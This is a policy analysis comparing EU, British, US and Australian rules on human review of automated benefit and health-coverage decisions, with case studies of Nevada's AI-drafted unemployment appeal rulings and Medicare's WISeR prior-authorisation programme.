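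Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for review, but the Act sets no minimum. These organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when they use it to make or help make decisions about them.

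Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives someone seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a parent find out that an agency doubted their childcare contract. But the explanation comes after the decision, and it need not include every record the agency used.

The Act comes closest to requiring verification in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If both people check the same photograph, they are still relying on a single source. The Act has no similar rule for decisions about benefits.

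The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July, which postponed many of these rules and took effect three days later. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt older systems.

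### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

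Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The Act does not mention the reviewer's time, access to evidence or record of disagreeing with the software. Ministers can define by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

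When an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person affected information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. All of this can happen after the decision has taken effect, so an agency could stop a family's payment before offering human intervention.

If staff were meaningfully involved, these particular safeguards do not apply. The involvement of temporary staff in HMRC's child benefit exercise could have been enough to take it outside the rule, even though nobody had looked at the payroll records first. HMRC now checks payroll data and gives people a month to reply, which is more protective than anything the Act requires. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a consultation on new guidance. The guidance could usefully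 explain what a reviewer must look at before their involvement counts as meaningful.

### The American memo on high-impact AI

In the United States, the most general federal policy is M-25-21, a memo that OMB issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It binds federal agencies but not state unemployment offices.

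*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists seven minimum practices in the federal guidance, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, and a way to seek remedies or appeal. The guidance comes closer than the European rules to requiring evidence that a system works in practice. But an agency could test the software thoroughly without measuring how many of its errors staff catch.

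The memo contains no general duty to consult a different source or to show people the data about them. OMB's previous memo, from 2024, required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, but the 2025 list does not include this requirement. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, though the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop, a news site, asked 28 of them about their progress. Some had complied, a few appeared to have missed the deadline, and others had reclassified their uses of AI. Some of the new classifications may be right, since a tool that summarises meetings does not need the same safeguards as one that recommends ending a benefit. But because all the duties depend on a single label, agencies have a reason to avoid it.

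### Australia after the Royal Commission

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services. The framework would give people a plain explanation of the process and a clear route to a review, and it would let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also wanted a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules might have exposed Robodebt's use of income averaging early.

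The government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. A year later the Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on what the framework should contain.

A narrower change, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations that use software to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people will have to describe those kinds of decision in their privacy policies, along with the kinds of personal information the software uses. This will help researchers and journalists find automated systems, but it would not have told Ms H, one of the Robodebt recipients, that her former employer had reported the wrong dates.

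Social security law has long allowed the head of the responsible department to use a computer program to make any decision they could make themselves. The program's decision counts as their own.

For a decision to stop a benefit, the four general rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Different source required | Review before the decision takes effect | Person's access to data | Reviewer | Measurement |
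|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Not always | On request | Authority and competence, under guidance | No specific duty |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | No | Oversight while the system is in use | Explanation on request | Competence, training, authority and support | Monitoring and logs |
| British 2025 Act | No | No | Information about the decision | Involvement must be "meaningful" | No specific duty |
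| US memo | No | Oversight, but no fixed stage | No specific right | Training and oversight | Testing and monitoring |

### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal rulings

Nevada uses AI to help decide unemployment appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state holds hearings by video and makes a transcript. A Google system compares the transcript with the law and relevant cases and recommends a decision. An appeals referee then verifies the findings and the legal provisions.

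*Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (Gizmodo) reported that Nevada would connect an existing language model to a database of state unemployment law and past appeals. The model retrieves relevant passages before it writes, which should make invented law less likely and easier to spot.

Disappointing accuracy delayed the launch of Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Carson Now's republished version of the article puts the total cost at $2.6 million and says the state had spent about $1.1 million of that when the tool was about to go into use in March 2026. A later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, complains that claimants may not know about the AI and cannot opt out.

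The design has several strengths. A hearing can bring in evidence that the original decision lacked, such as an employer's account of why someone left a job. The referee has legal authority and checks the draft before the ruling takes effect. A referee who heard the testimony may also notice if the transcript omits "not" from an important answer, which someone reading only the draft would miss.

The time referees spend checking drafts is a greater concern. Suppose a referee needs two hours to write a ruling, and 90 minutes to check a draft against the testimony and the law. The tool then saves half an hour. If the referee spends only ten minutes on the draft, the tool saves nearly two hours, but the extra 80 minutes come from checking less. Recording how long referees spend on each draft would help Nevada tell whether they are saving time by checking less.

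The agency still has a good reason to use AI, because it has a backlog and a limited number of referees. A careful ruling in December does little for a claimant who should have received benefits in March and has since lost their home.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a larger test of AI review, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), on 1 January 2026. The test covers more than a dozen treatments in six states, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors either ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to assess the requests.

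The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, excludes emergency services and other care that patients cannot safely wait for from the programme. Its programme page promises that licensed clinicians will decide every recommendation not to pay. The review therefore comes before the refusal, and the clinician can examine medical evidence from the patient's doctor. On paper, this is a much stronger safeguard than a right to human intervention afterwards.

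Some early figures suggest that clinicians change results. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing The Washington Post, reports that about 62 per cent of requests in Texas received initial approval, rising to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest. If both percentages refer to the same requests, physicians approved about 58 per cent of those they reviewed. But the figures cover one state over a short period and do not show how many of the remaining refusals were correct.

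The reviews were poorly organised, however. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, CMS had learned that doctors and patients had received no decision letters. The Washington contractor had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals.

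The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained these and other records by suing CMS. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one refused more requests than it approved. CMS chose treatments that it considered prone to waste or fraud, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong.

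The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS that its software would not be ready, and said it would approve every request automatically in the meantime. This default was sensible for patients but removed the check on waste. Some Ohio doctors still complained in March that their patients had waited weeks for a response. As in New Zealand, a rule about who reviews a case did not help people whose cases were waiting in a queue.

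The contractors' pay raises a different problem, because they earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay a claim. CMS audits their work and adjusts their pay for accuracy and timeliness, but EFF found that low scores reduce that pay by only 5 to 10 per cent. A contractor also loses its payment for a refusal reversed on appeal.

Suppose a contractor earns $200 for each refusal and correctly refuses 4,000 requests, which brings in $800,000. It also wrongly refuses 1,000 others, and 100 of those patients appeal and win. The contractor is paid for the remaining 4,900 refusals, or $980,000. A 10 per cent penalty on the total leaves it with $882,000, which is $82,000 more than it would have earned from the correct refusals alone. CMS can also demand a plan to correct problems and withhold payment, as it threatened to do in Ohio. But a reviewer's legal authority to approve a request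 is less reassuring if the reviewer's employer makes money from refusals.

WISeR seems to have reduced the use of the treatments it targets. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent relative to other states, and other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Services outside the programme did not change significantly. The fall could include both unnecessary treatments and useful ones that reviewers refused or doctors stopped requesting. Hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

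In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's decision times, approvals, refusals and appeal rates. These figures would show where patients wait longest but not how many refusals were wrong.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the document launching the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. In June, a House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill containing the ban stalled. The temporary spending law that left the programme running expires on 11 December 2026, while CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

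### Should every decision get the same review?

Agencies argue that they cannot afford to have a person review every case. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quotes federal health officials as saying that advance approval can help contain costs and reduce fraud. CMS also cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. A rule meant to protect claimants can make them wait longer for their money if each review takes staff away from other cases. Checking a $20 correction may also cost more than $20.

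The staff time required is a good reason not to review every output, but agencies can save much of it by reviewing only the adverse ones. Suppose software assesses 100,000 applications and recommends refusing 15,000, and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every application would take about 33,300 hours, while reviewing only the proposed refusals would take 5,000. Eligible people whom the software approves would not have to wait for a review. WISeR takes this approach and requires a clinician only for refusals.

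The amount of checking can also depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *w* be the share of proposed decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a check catches, *h* the average harm from a wrong decision, and *k* the cost of a check, including any harm from delay. Checking is worthwhile, on average, if

*wch* > *k*.

If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, a $50 check that catches 80 per cent of the errors pays for itself when a wrong decision does more than $1,250 of harm. If 30 per cent are wrong, the threshold falls to about $208. An agency therefore needs to know its error rate before it can claim that review costs too much.

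Harm also depends on whether the agency can undo the decision. It can repay a missed $100 with the next payment, so withholding that amount may need little more than a notice and an easy way to object. Decisions that could take away someone's home or delay necessary surgery justify contacting another source and having someone with real authority examine the evidence first. A fraud finding justifies the same checks because it can affect a person's reputation and future claims long after the agency has returned the money.

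A sliding scale is weak because the agency usually decides how much harm its own mistakes cause. It may record a $100 cut as trivial when a family needed the money for food that week. Software can also repeat a small mistake many times. A rule that wrongly takes $100 from each of 100,000 people does $10 million of damage, even if no single case would justify a $50 check. The agency could find such a fault by verifying a few hundred randomly chosen cases before applying the rule to everyone, at a cost of perhaps $20,000.
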